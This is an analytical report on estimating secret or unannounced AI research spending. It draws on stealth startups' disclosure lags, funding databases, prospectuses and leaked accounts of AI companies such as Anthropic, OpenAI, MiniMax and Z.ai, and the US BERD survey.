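GeekWire (2026) reported that Bezos described the work publicly on 20 May 2026, after an interviewer suggested that it was about robotics. Three weeks later Prometheus announced a $12 billion round and a staff of about 150. Bezos explained to CNBC that "the story is kind of leaking out" and that people would otherwise fill the void with nonsense. Even then, the company remained partly in stealth. According to Axios' *Prometheus, Jeff Bezos' AI startup, is now worth $41 billion* (2026), the founders would not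 explain how they were training their models or discuss a reported plan to raise $100 billion to buy industrial companies.

Discovery Loop became public on 5 August 2026, when *Google DeepMind shakeup* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Jeff Dean, Oriol Vinyals, Quoc Le and Sanjay Ghemawat were leaving Google to start it. On 2 December, the company announced that it had closed a $1.2 billion seed round, the first main round of investment in a new company. *Ex-Google chief scientist Jeff Dean’s AI startup* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) reports that the team has 43 people and lists Google's parent company, Alphabet, and more than 200 individuals among the investors. The founders presumably made plans before they resigned, and some investors may have committed money well before the round closed, so the delays before disclosure are longer than these dates suggest.

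Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to build superintelligence, was listed in a public register before its main founder was named there. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six “cofounders”*, found from Companies House records that Geordie Rose, a Canadian entrepreneur, had set it up in November 2025. The main founder, the well-known DeepMind researcher David Silver, became a director only in January 2026, after officially leaving DeepMind. Anyone searching the register for Silver's name before then would have missed the company. A spokesperson described Rose as a friend who had helped to get the company running, and there is no sign that the arrangement was meant to conceal anything. Fortune reported the new company on 30 January, and a $1.1 billion seed round followed in April. Six more cofounders came to light in September, after updating their LinkedIn profiles.

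Emulate came to public attention through its fundraising. Three former DeepMind researchers founded it in August 2026 to build world models, AI systems that simulate how the physical world behaves. On 17 September, Dina (2026), in *Former DeepMind world-model researchers’ startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M*, relayed reports by the Financial Times and Bloomberg. One valued the company at $3.7 billion before the new investment, the other at $3 billion. The terms were not final, and Emulate did not comment.

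Anandkumar and Jenik chose to keep building their company, Accelerated Understanding. It already existed when they met Bajaj in late 2024, but it did not launch publicly until 25 August 2026, when it had a finished AI model for physics to show. The founders had developed the model on computer clusters supplied by partners they would not name, and Anandkumar declined to discuss funding. Tracking departures would probably not have helped detect the company, because Anandkumar is a professor at Caltech and professors can start companies without resigning.

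| Company | Start to first report or launch | First report to confirmed funding | Money | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus | About a year | 7 months | $6.2 billion, then $12 billion | About 150 |
| Discovery Loop | Start date unknown | 4 months | $1.2 billion | 43 |
| Ineffable Intelligence | 2 to 3 months | 2 to 3 months | $1.1 billion | 7 named cofounders |
| Emulate | 2 to 7 weeks | Unconfirmed when reported | Up to $700 million, under discussion | 3 named founders |
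| Accelerated Understanding | At least 20 months | Undisclosed at launch | Unknown | 2 named founders |

Most of these discoveries came from people with inside knowledge, resignations and LinkedIn profiles, and none appears to have come from Form D filings or patents. Five prominent companies are too few, and too unusual, to give a reliable average lag, but they show that a company's existence and its funding can become public at very different times. For example, the public already knew about Ineffable Intelligence and Discovery Loop when they announced their billion-dollar rounds.

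### Why the latest quarter looks too small

Funding databases, like directories of models, are least complete for recent months. Many rounds appear in them late, for example when an investor answers a survey or a company announces an old round together with a new one, and may then be listed under their original dates.

Suppose that 100 AI startups raise seed money every quarter. A database learns of 60 of these rounds by the end of the same quarter, 20 more in the next quarter, and 10 in each of the two quarters after that. At the end of the year it would contain:

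| Quarter | Rounds that took place | Rounds in the database at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 100 |
| Second | 100 | 90 |
| Third | 100 | 80 |
| Fourth | 100 | 60 |

Funding activity seems to have fallen by 40 per cent, although it has not changed. An analyst who knows the usual delays can correct for them by dividing each figure by the share normally known at that stage. For the fourth quarter, this gives 60 / 0.6 = 100. Insurers use much the same method to estimate accidents that customers have not yet reported. A simpler safeguard is to compare the first figure published for this quarter with the first figures published for earlier quarters.

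Both methods assume that secrecy has stayed the same. If startups had become more secretive, and the database contained only 50 rounds by the end of the fourth quarter, the correction would give 50 / 0.6, or about 83. The analyst would then report a fall of 17 per cent that had not happened. Neither method can correct for rounds that never reach the database.

Companies that file a Form D usually do so promptly, so the study of missing notices suggests that late entries probably come mostly from rounds without one, which are more often small and early. A single round can also dominate dollar totals. For example, a total of AI startup investment compiled in early November 2025 would have missed the $6.2 billion that Prometheus had raised or was about to raise.

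Some databases may instead date a round by its announcement. This keeps their old totals fixed but puts money raised in secret in the wrong quarter. Databases also overstate funding when they include talks that later fail or rounds that turn out smaller than reported.

### How much money is hidden at one time

The amount of money that unannounced startups have raised, at any one time, depends on how much flows into them and how long they stay unannounced:

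money hidden at one time = yearly flow into unannounced companies × average lag in years

If stealth startups raise $10 billion a year, and the public learns of each sum an average of six months after the company receives it, then about $5 billion is hidden at a typical moment. This figure doesn't measure research spending, because most companies spend what they raise over several years.

HubSpot's *What is a stealth startup?* estimates that stealth startups worldwide raised more than $1.6 billion in 365 deals in 2020. If that money stayed hidden for a year on average, about $1.6 billion would have been hidden at any one time. An average of six months would halve that amount, and two years would double it. The amount for AI would have been smaller, because the estimate covers startups of every kind. The estimate also leaves out deals that nobody had noticed. It is too old to indicate current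 funding, since the first $6.2 billion reported for Prometheus was almost four times as much.

The flow for 2026 has to be an assumption, so the table below uses three values: $3 billion for a year with many small secret rounds and no giant one, $10 billion for a year with one company like Prometheus, and $30 billion for a year with several.

| Yearly flow into unannounced AI startups | Lag of 3 months | Lag of 6 months | Lag of 12 months |
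|---|---|---|---|
| $3 billion | $0.75 billion | $1.5 billion | $3 billion |
| $10 billion | $2.5 billion | $5 billion | $10 billion |
| $30 billion | $7.5 billion | $15 billion | $30 billion |

The results differ by a factor of 40, though the assumptions behind them are all fairly plausible. Better information about a few giant rounds would narrow the range far more than better information about hundreds of small ones. For Prometheus, even the basic dates are unknown. If the whole $6.2 billion arrived a year before the first report, the hidden total was $6.2 billion higher throughout that year. If it arrived three months before, the hidden total was about $1.6 billion higher on average over the year.

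The average lag must be weighted by dollars, not by companies. Suppose that in one year 100 startups raise $5 million each and stay hidden for two years, while one startup raises $6 billion and stays hidden for six months. The average company stays hidden for almost two years, and multiplying that by the total flow of $6.5 billion gives about $13 billion. Weighting by dollars gives the correct figure of $4 billion ($0.5 billion × 2 plus $6 billion × 0.5).

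The formula also assumes a steady flow, so using last year's flow underestimates the hidden money when funding is growing fast. If investment doubles every year and the lag is one year, the estimate will be half the true amount.

### Whether a large startup can stay hidden

Much of the evidence supports the common view that a large AI startup can't stay hidden for long, because it needs investors, staff and chips, all of which involve people who may talk. Emulate's funding talks reached the press within weeks of its founding, and large rounds with many investors are the most likely to come with a Form D. Frontier AI is the hardest to hide because of its cost. Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* put the cost of training a frontier-sized model in late 2025 at hundreds of millions of dollars, soon to approach $1 billion.

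Famous founders are even less likely to go unnoticed. OpenAI executive Ilya Sutskever left the company in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence the following month. Unknown engineers would attract less attention, but they would also find it harder to raise a billion dollars.

News of Prometheus leaked, but only after about a year, even though potential recruits, investors and several suppliers of computing power must have known something. It helped that Bezos was the largest backer in the first big round, because a founder who can provide most of the money has fewer people to persuade and may not need to show outsiders any results. Accelerated Understanding went even longer without a public launch while using other companies' computer clusters, but it may have been much smaller.

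The argument's weakness is that outsiders can study only startups that have surfaced. Suppose founders start 10 secret companies every year, of which five become public after one year and five after five years. Someone who examines companies founded in the past three years will find only those that surfaced after one year and conclude that secrecy lasts about a year, when the true average is three. Applying the formula to companies instead of dollars gives 10 × 3 = 30 hidden companies at any time once this pattern has held for five years, and 25 of them will be companies that stay hidden for five years.

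This problem is most serious for small companies. A team of 10 people with a few million dollars can work for years and shut down without anyone outside noticing, and there may be hundreds of such teams. A company that has raised billions from outside investors will probably become publicly known within a year or two, even if its research stays secret, because the number of people who know about it keeps growing.

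Among the five startups above, only Prometheus appears to have raised more than $1 billion before it was first publicly reported. If one company of that kind surfaces each year, after a year in hiding, on average one is hidden at any time. Allowing for others that stay hidden longer, two or three would not be surprising. Three companies, each with as much money as Prometheus had when it was first reported, would hold about $19 billion in total.

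## What AI companies' accounts reveal about research spending

Funding records show how much money a company has received. Outsiders need its accounts to find out how much it has spent and on what. Privately owned AI developers seldom publish their accounts until they are about to sell shares to the public. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai did so before listing in Hong Kong in January 2026. Their prospectuses gave their spending on research compute, so Denain and Wu could check whether OpenAI was unusual in spending so little of its research compute budget on final training runs.

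| Company | Period of spending | Research compute | Share spent on final training runs | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | About $4.5 billion |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | About $109 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | About $189 million |

Final training runs accounted for less than half of the spending at all three companies, although OpenAI's budget was more than 20 times as large as either of the others. But only the research compute totals for MiniMax and Z.ai in the table come from filings. OpenAI's total comes from press reports, and Epoch AI estimated the cost of the final runs for all three.

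### Converting operations into dollars

Denain and Wu converted the training compute figures in Epoch AI's database, which count arithmetic operations, into money with a formula:

cost = operations / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Peak speed is the most operations a chip can do in a second, and utilisation is the fraction of that speed it achieves in practice. Multiplying peak speed by utilisation and then by 3,600 gives the operations one chip does in an hour. Dividing the total number of operations by this figure gives the chip-hours needed, and multiplying those by the going rental rate gives their cost.

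For most models, Denain and Wu assumed H800 chips, a version of Nvidia's H100 for the Chinese market, with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. They put the rental price at $1.50 to $3.00 an hour and utilisation in the main stage of training at 15 to 35 per cent. This utilisation is lower than Epoch AI usually assumes, because the H800 has slower memory and exchanges data with other chips more slowly.

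Llama 2 was not in their sample, but it is a convenient example because the number of operations used to train it, 8.4 × 10²³, is fairly well established. At 25 per cent utilisation, an H800 does about 8.9 × 10¹⁷ operations an hour, so the training would take roughly 940,000 chip-hours and cost $1.9 million at $2 an hour. It would cost $4.7 million at 15 per cent utilisation and $3 an hour, and $1.0 million at 35 per cent and $1.50. The estimate can therefore vary almost fivefold even when the number of operations is known.

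When the number of operations is also uncertain, the range becomes much wider. For Hailuo 02, a video model from MiniMax, Denain and Wu estimate a cost of between $5 million and $51 million, with a median of $18 million. They defend the large figure by noting that the Hailuo models brought in about a third of MiniMax's revenue. Without the Hailuo family, final runs would be only about 12 per cent of MiniMax's research compute spending, much the same as at Z.ai. Denain and Wu regard this share as a lower bound because they removed the cost of training Hailuo but could not remove the cost of the experiments behind it. The apparent difference between MiniMax and the other two companies still depends heavily on the uncertain estimate for Hailuo 02.

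To combine these uncertainties, Denain and Wu repeated the calculation 50,000 times with values drawn at random from the ranges. Each time, they applied the same price and utilisation to every model, reasoning that these depend mostly on market conditions. If the assumed price is too low for one model, it is therefore too low for all of them, so the errors do not cancel out.

Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, uses chips inefficiently because the model spends most of the time generating answers. Denain and Wu give its utilisation as 5 to 20 per cent in their main text but 1 to 10 per cent in their appendix, so it is unclear which range they assumed. The lower range would make this stage about three times as expensive and raise the share of spending on final runs.

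### Matching spending to models

A company pays for a model's development before releasing it, so Denain and Wu compared each period of spending with the models released in a period one quarter later. For example, they compared MiniMax's spending from October 2024 to September 2025 with the models it released from January to December 2025.

The experiments behind a model may start much earlier than that, which matters when budgets are growing fast. Suppose a company spends $100 million on experiments for its first model. The next year it spends $50 million on that model's final run and $300 million on experiments for a second, larger model. The final run is 14 per cent of the second year's budget ($50 million of $350 million) but a third of the cost of developing the first model ($50 million of $150 million). The published figures are shares of a year's budget, not shares of a typical model's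 cost.

Growth of this order is realistic. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) reports that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. It also reports that OpenAI's compute spending has been tripling each year. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's 2026 commitments for computing of all kinds at about $50 billion. The share was measured on $5 billion of research compute in 2024 and may no longer hold.

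The total for Z.ai is also incomplete. It covers the fees that Z.ai paid to outside suppliers of computing power, but not the cost of research on its own machines. That cost was probably a small part of the full total, but including it would lower the share spent on final runs.

### What the remainder pays for

Some of the rest of the research compute budget pays for the trial runs, generated data and failed jobs behind models that the company later releases, so it should not all be counted as spending on secret projects. The company may never publish the details of this work, but the public knows about the resulting product. Unreleased models are only one of several items in this part of the budget, and Denain and Wu cannot separate them from the others using either prospectus.

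The remainder is therefore closer to an upper limit on the computing budget for secret projects than to an estimate of it. Epoch AI calculates it by subtraction, so it also includes any error in the estimated cost of the final runs. But if even a tenth of OpenAI's remainder in 2024 went on models it never released, that would be about $450 million, nearly as much as it spent on the final runs of all the models it did release.

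The remainder also includes models built for individual customers, since Denain and Wu counted only public releases. They expect the effect to be small, because such models are probably public ones with a little extra training.

Companies behind the frontier might need a smaller remainder, because they can copy what has already worked. MiniMax's share fits this idea, and Anthropic has accused the company of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. Z.ai's share does not fit, and Denain and Wu consider the evidence too weak to settle the question, because it covers only three companies and has wide margins of error.

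### Staff, computing power and share-based pay

Epoch AI has also used the two Chinese prospectuses to divide each company's total expenses, including non-cash items such as share-based pay:

| Millions of dollars | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Research compute | 142 | 183 |
| Inference | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 48 | 72 |
| Other | 86 | 48 |
| Total expenses | 314 | 312 |
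| Revenue | 53 | 27 |

Research compute was 45 per cent of MiniMax's expenses and 59 per cent of Z.ai's. Staff, including those who do no research, accounted for 15 and 23 per cent. An estimate of these companies' research spending based on the number of researchers and their salaries would miss most of it.

The table gives $142 million for MiniMax's research compute over nine months, but Denain and Wu give $141 million for 12 months that include the same nine. If both figures cover the same kinds of spending, the 12-month figure is too low, and final runs took less than 22.6 per cent of the true total.

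Anthropic's accounts are far larger and more recent. The company filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and added third-quarter results in an amendment a week later. The figures are provisional. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the usual warning that the information "is not complete and may be changed", and the interim accounts in the amendment are unaudited, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026).

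Anthropic's research and development expense was $9.74 billion in the first half of 2026, more than Merck, Eli Lilly or Pfizer spent, according to a chart from the magazine R&D World shown alongside Buntz (2026), *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development*. Its compute and infrastructure expense, which also bears directly on research, was $8.945 billion for the same six months, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

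Adding the two lines together would count some costs twice. Research and development expense groups costs by purpose, while compute and infrastructure expense groups them by what the company bought, so the cost of a chip running an experiment belongs in both. Anthropic had revenue of $16.286 billion and an operating loss of $693 million, so its operating expenses were about $16.98 billion. The two lines total $18.69 billion, so at least $1.7 billion appears in both.

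The real overlap is much larger. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that research took most of the $8.9 billion and that customers' share was estimated at less than a third. If research took everything that customers did not, Anthropic spent at least $6.0 billion on research compute in six months, about 61 per cent of its research and development expense. That would leave up to $3.8 billion for staff and everything else. The split can only be estimated, partly because the same chips can presumably serve customers during the day and run experiments at night.

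Anthropic's staff are unusually expensive, at more than $100,000 per person per month according to *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (Hale, 2026). An average this high almost certainly includes share-based pay, which is a cost to existing shareholders but uses no cash. As a company's valuation rises, the shares it grants to new researchers can become a larger expense even though the researchers do no more work.

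The amended prospectus allows a rough estimate of Anthropic's share-based pay. The company made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, but its adjusted operating profit, which excludes share-based pay and charitable charges, was 15 per cent of revenue, or about $2.5 billion. The difference is about $3.1 billion. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, attributes $2 billion of charges to a programme that matches employees' donations. The remaining $1.1 billion or so is probably nearly all share-based pay.

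Higher spending can also reflect higher prices. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a research firm's profile of the company, puts compute and infrastructure expense at $9.863 billion for the third quarter, more than for the entire first half. Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of this computing power under short-term commitments, which it says cost significantly more than its long-term contracts. If the premium were 50 per cent (an invented figure), the same computing power would have cost about $3.3 billion under a long-term contract. An analyst who ignored the premium would overestimate how much computing power Anthropic had gained.

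A prospectus must also describe the risks to the business, which can reveal something about the research. In the amendment, Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently" meet its own safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". The accounts do not show this because they report research spending as a total, not by project.

### OpenAI's leaked accounts and SpaceX's filings

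The journalist Ed Zitron reported OpenAI's leaked audited accounts for 2025, and the Financial Times verified them, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion.

About half of the costs, roughly $17 billion, went to Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI and its largest supplier of computing power. This sum does not measure OpenAI's research compute. A good part of it must have paid for inference, because Microsoft received about 81 per cent of OpenAI's cost of revenue, which is mainly the cost of serving customers. The sum also excludes any research compute that OpenAI bought from other suppliers.

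Net losses are an even worse guide to research spending. OpenAI's net loss was $60.4 billion, about $40 billion more than its operating loss. Cape Fear Advisors attribute the difference to instruments such as convertible notes, which the company must revalue as its own value rises. The same effect explains most of Anthropic's $80.7 billion net loss in the first half, when its operating loss was only $693 million. In both cases, the extra loss reflects a rise in the value of investors' stakes rather than money the company spent.

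SpaceX's AI segment was formerly xAI, a private company that published no accounts. SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in May, brought that business into the public reporting system. US accounting rules require listed companies to report a measure of profit or loss for each main segment. But a segment's loss is a poor measure of its research spending, because it also depends on sales, marketing and the running of data centres.

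According to the prospectus, Anthropic will pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity in two groups of SpaceX data centres, although either company can cancel on 90 days' notice. Adding SpaceX's spending on those data centres to Anthropic's payments for using them counts the same computing power twice. If Anthropic paid the full rate throughout the third quarter, the contract cost it $3.75 billion, or 38 per cent of its compute and infrastructure expense. Given the short notice period, the contract may also account for much of the expensive short-term computing power.

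Accounting rules also make owners and renters of chips hard to compare. A company that rents chips records the cost as it uses them, while one that buys them spreads the cost over several years as depreciation. In a year of heavy construction, the buyer's expenses can therefore be far lower than the cash it pays out. In later years its expenses can be higher than its cash spending, because it is still recording depreciation on chips it has already paid for.

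### Traces in suppliers' and investors' filings

Before a private company publishes accounts, outsiders can look for mentions of it in the accounts of companies that do business with it. Cape Fear Advisors found 999 SEC filings that named Anthropic between 1 January and 17 July 2026, when Anthropic had published none of its own. Most came from investment funds that held a stake in Anthropic. A few recorded large contracts, including the SpaceX agreement and a 20-year data-centre lease from TeraWulf.

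This method tends to miss the largest contracts. A supplier as big as Google or Amazon can include a huge customer in a company-wide total without naming it, while a small supplier may have to announce the same customer separately because it matters more to the business. Broadcom guaranteed $29 billion of financing for chips that Anthropic would use. It named Anthropic in its press release but referred only to "a customer" in its filing. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, announced a contract with Anthropic that the press valued at $6.8 billion, but Cape Fear Advisors found no mention of Anthropic in CoreWeave's 2026 filings.

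Anthropic's prospectus supplied one of the largest missing figures, the company's commitment to Google's cloud business. Rijo reports that it was about $121.3 billion in the amended version, up from $114.5 billion a week earlier. Such contracts are little guide to research spending, however, because Anthropic can use the same computing power to serve customers.

Securities regulators can add to what a prospectus reveals. In a May 2026 letter made public in July, SEC staff asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing its contract with Anthropic as a separate document.

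### How earlier estimates compare with the accounts

Anthropic's prospectus provides a rare chance to check outsiders' earlier estimates. Epoch AI, relying on figures reported by The Information, had estimated Anthropic's 2025 revenue at $4.5 billion, its spending on research compute at $4.1 billion and its spending on inference at $2.7 billion. Revenue in the prospectus was $4.585 billion, so the revenue estimate was less than 2 per cent too low.

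The compute estimate also looks good, as far as the published figures allow a check. It comes to $6.8 billion for research compute and inference together. Anthropic reported $4.381 billion of compute and infrastructure expense for the first nine months of 2025, which leaves about $2.4 billion for the last quarter. The filed figures work out at about $2.0 billion for the quarter before and $3.4 billion for the quarter after. The $2.4 billion is between these but closer to the lower figure, so the estimate is more likely to be slightly too low than too high.

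How that total divides between research and customers is less certain. Epoch AI derived its inference figure from a reported gross margin of 40 per cent, treating the other 60 per cent of revenue as the cost of inference. This makes inference about 40 per cent of all computing, compared with less than a third in the filed figures for early 2026. Anthropic may have shifted computing power towards research in the meantime. But the cost of revenue can also include items such as payment processing and customer support, and counting them as inference would understate the research share.

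Profit is much harder to estimate, even for the company. Late in the second quarter, Anthropic forecast an operating profit of $559 million on revenue of $10.9 billion, according to Buntz. The filed figures were $974 million and $11.555 billion. The forecast was 6 per cent too low for revenue and, by implication, about 2 per cent too low for costs, but 43 per cent too low for profit. Small errors in two large numbers can produce a large error in the difference between them. Estimates of hidden research that subtract known spending from a total have the same weakness.

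Whether an estimate was too high or too low sometimes depends on which profit figure it is compared with. In July 2026, *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026) forecast a third-quarter profit of more than $1 billion. This was far too optimistic compared with the operating loss of $567 million, but correct, though cautious, compared with the adjusted profit of about $2.5 billion. A useful estimate of profit or spending has to state whether it includes share-based pay and unusual charges.

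Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025) relayed a report in September 2025 that OpenAI's cloud computing bill for the year would exceed $15 billion. The leaked accounts put payments to Microsoft alone at about $17 billion. The two figures do not cover exactly the same spending, but the earlier one was clearly close and, if anything, low.

Most of these errors are underestimates, which makes sense for companies growing so fast. An estimate based on information a few months old will be too low if the company has since grown faster than expected. But the sample is small and mostly concerns one very successful company. Estimates for a company whose growth had stalled could easily be too high.

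### Why model costs and funding totals mislead

Press reports often measure AI research by the cost of training a particular model, which greatly understates research spending. The final training runs for all the models MiniMax released in 2025 cost an estimated $32 million, while the company spent $141 million on research compute. Total spending on research compute, which excludes staff costs, was about four times the cost of final training runs at MiniMax, eight times at Z.ai and ten times at OpenAI.

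A competitor that already knows how a model was made can skip many of the experiments, so the cost of the final training run is a better guide than total R&D spending to what it would have to spend on a copy. That figure leaves out what the original developer spent on experiments that failed.

By contrast, funding totals overstate past research spending when a company has not yet spent the money. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. Much of the money had only just arrived. According to Sacra, Anthropic raised $30 billion in a round that closed in February 2026 and $65 billion in a round announced in May. The $141 billion would therefore be a huge overestimate of its past research spending.

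The other $10 billion is not the amount Anthropic has spent either. Its research and development expense in the first half of 2026 alone was almost as large. Customers had been paying for much of its work, and Mowshowitz puts its cash flow for those six months at $3.9 billion above zero. For any company, the full calculation is:

money spent = cash at the start + money raised + receipts from customers − cash at the end

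Leaving out the customers makes little difference for a startup that has nothing to sell, but it makes an enormous difference for Anthropic.

Cash figures can also mislead. Anthropic reported liquidity of $146.6 billion at the end of September, but $14.8 billion of this was undrawn credit. SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026) shows that its cash rose from $24.7 billion at the end of 2025 to $51.3 billion at the end of September 2026. SpaceX can spend that money on rockets and satellites as well as AI, so even a precise cash figure does not show how much it could spend on AI research.

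Commitments to buy computing power are an even less direct measure of past research spending. Anthropic's commitments total about $895.4 billion, but only $69.8 billion falls due in the year after September 2026, and some payments run until 2045. The commitments will also pay for inference as well as research, as its current computing bill does.

The same reasoning applies to money held by stealth startups. If three of them had $19 billion in total and spent it evenly over four years, they would spend just under $5 billion a year, only part of it on research. Anthropic's research and development expense for just six months was slightly more than twice that annual total.

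## Official research statistics and projects inside large technology companies

Nearly all of Anthropic's and OpenAI's spending relates to AI, so their accounts give a fair idea of the scale of their research. Alphabet and Meta also run search, advertising and social media businesses, and their accounts combine AI research with research for those businesses. Government statisticians might seem better placed to separate out the AI research, because they can require companies to answer questions about it.

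### The US survey of business research

The main official source in the United States has been the Business Enterprise Research and Development Survey. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES) ran it with the Census Bureau, which collected the answers. It covered for-profit companies with at least 10 employees in the country. It left out nonprofit institutes and federally funded research centres, so it did not measure secret work at government laboratories.

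The 2023 survey drew its sample from a list of 1,157,000 companies. About 32,000 of them had previously reported research, and the survey went to 21,000 of these and 25,000 of the others. It always included companies with very large research budgets or payrolls, plus a partly random selection of the rest. A company selected with a one-in-20 chance counted as 20 companies in the results. The survey was therefore very unlikely to miss Alphabet or Microsoft, but it might include only one in 20 of the smallest companies.

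NCSES defines research and development as planned, creative work done to gain new knowledge or find new uses for existing knowledge. Routine testing and market research do not count. Its definition of AI is broad and includes speech recognition, recommendations on websites and software that forecasts sales. It covers both training a frontier model and a retailer's work on better demand forecasts. The survey had no separate question about frontier AI.

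For 2023, companies reported $62.4 billion of AI research they funded themselves and $2.4 billion funded by others, according to NCSES's *Business Enterprise Research and Development Survey aggregate estimates, by questionnaire reference*. The total of $64.8 billion was 9 per cent of the $722 billion that companies spent on all research in the United States, according to NCSES's *Business R&D Performance in the United States Increases to $722 Billion*.

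NCSES's annual table *Companies with domestic R&D paid for by the company and others* lists AI R&D spending of $20.6 billion for 2020, $28.9 billion for 2021 and $37.0 billion for 2022. From 2020 to 2022, spending rose by 79 per cent, while the number of companies doing AI research rose by about 11 per cent, from 3,580 to 3,960. Most of the growth therefore seems to have come from higher spending per company.

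The 75 per cent increase in 2023 is much harder to interpret. Total business research grew by only 4.4 per cent that year. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, companies may have started more AI research, described more of their existing research as AI, or both.

NCSES also indicates that more than half of each part of its 2023 AI figure is estimated, by filling in missing answers or giving extra weight to the companies that responded. Overall, 71 per cent of companies responded, and respondents accounted for 94 per cent of known research companies when weighted by size. But many companies that return the questionnaire leave detailed questions blank, either because their accounting systems cannot supply the figure or because they refuse as a matter of policy.

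NCSES fills such gaps using the company's earlier answers or those of similar companies. For the largest companies, analysts may use the website or annual report instead. If a company leaves the AI question blank to protect a large and unusual secret project, the resulting estimate will probably be too low, because it will reflect only the company's past work, its competitors' work, or what the company has already made public.

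### How a secret project enters the national total

Companies have less reason to hide research from the Census Bureau than from the public. The bureau's *About BERD* explains that US law requires companies to answer the BERD survey and forbids the bureau from publishing answers in a way that could identify a business. NCSES also withholds any figure in its tables that would reveal too much about one company.

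Suppose a company spends $30 billion on research, including $3 billion on an unannounced AI project. If it answers truthfully, the national total will include the $30 billion and the AI total will include the $3 billion, but readers of the published tables couldn't tell that the project existed. Approved researchers can study individual companies' answers at secure government data centres, but they would find only a single total for the company's AI research, not a list of projects.

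The figure for total research spending is more likely to include a secret project than the figure for AI is. A company starts from the research expense in its accounts, which should include the project's cost even if the person filling in the form hasn't heard of it. To divide that expense by technology, the company needs someone who knows what the money was for. The survey goes to one coordinator in each company, who collects answers from accountants and research managers. A very secretive team might not tell them that its work is AI.

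### New companies and late results

Young companies are the most likely to be missing from the survey. To be in the sampling frame for 2023, a company needed at least 10 employees on 12 March 2022. A company that hired its first employee in April 2022 could therefore do research for 20 months without any of it being counted. The weights could not correct for this because they only extend the results to companies in the frame. Elon Musk's xAI, founded in March 2023, was too new to be included. Under the same rule, Prometheus would have been missing from a 2025 survey however many people it hired that year.

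NCSES considers this kind of error minimal, which is plausible for business research as a whole because companies with fewer than 250 employees did only 9 per cent of it in 2023. The error will be more serious in a field where a company can raise billions of dollars in its first year.

A different survey, the Annual Business Survey, covers companies with one to nine employees. According to NCSES, the round covering 2023 sampled 330,000 of about 5.6 million businesses. Its results came out in August 2026, more than two and a half years after 2023 ended.

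The main survey was also slow. The Census Bureau's *About BERD* said the questionnaires for 2024 would go out in March 2025 and be due back in May. NCSES then listed 29 October 2026 for its next release, almost 22 months after the end of 2024. *Useful Stats*, from SSTI, a US group that promotes regional innovation, puts total business research for 2024 at $765 billion but gives no figure for AI. In November 2026, the St. Louis Fed's *The Changing Face of U.S. Corporate R&D Investment* (2026) described AI-related research spending as surging, but its figures on who pays for business research were still for 2023, according to EconoTimes' *US businesses fund larger share of corporate research spending* (2026).

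Asking companies about their plans does not solve the problem of delay. In the 2023 survey, companies projected about $815 billion of research in the United States for 2024, about $50 billion more than the total SSTI reports.

The Census Bureau's *Business Enterprise Research and Development Survey (BERD)* says that the bureau discontinued the survey after the 2024 survey year and moved its questions to the Annual Business Survey. The new survey's larger sample may improve coverage of small companies, but the change of method could also make the 2025 figures hard to compare with earlier ones, at a time when AI spending was growing very fast.

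Company accounts are much more up to date, so they can show changes early. *Digital firms drive surge in business R&D* (Gibson, 2026) reports figures from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, on the companies that spend most on research. Their research spending rose in 2025 and then began rising much faster, while government research budgets fell by 2.7 per cent after inflation. These figures cover all research, not only AI.

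### Research lines in the accounts of large companies

The accounts of the largest technology companies contain huge amounts of research spending that have little to do with frontier AI. Figures from their annual reports for 2023 can be compared with the survey's for the same year:

| Company | Name of the line | Amount in 2023 | Other work included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Research and development | $45.4 billion | Search, advertising, Android, self-driving cars |
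| Meta | Research and development | $38.5 billion | Social networks, headsets and smart glasses |
| Amazon | Technology and infrastructure | $85.6 billion | Running websites, servers and data centres |
| Microsoft | Research and development | $27.2 billion (year to June) | Windows, Office, games |

The four lines total about $197 billion, three times the survey's figure for AI research at all companies in the United States. The comparison is loose because the accounts cover the whole world. Still, most of the $197 billion cannot have been AI research, let alone frontier AI research, unless a very large part of it was spent abroad or the survey missed a great deal.

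Amazon's line is the least useful of the four for estimating AI research because it combines engineers' pay with the cost of servers, electricity and buildings for the cloud business, which rents computing power to customers. Treating the line as AI research would therefore count the electricity that runs other companies' websites. BOND's *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a slide deck from an investment firm, uses a figure for all of Amazon because the company does not report research spending for its cloud business separately.

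The research expense in company accounts also differs from research as the survey defines it. In 2023, companies reported $897.5 billion of worldwide research expense to the survey and made adjustments of $65.8 billion, which left $831.7 billion. The adjustments lowered the figure by about 7 per cent on average, but the reduction could be much larger for a company like Amazon.

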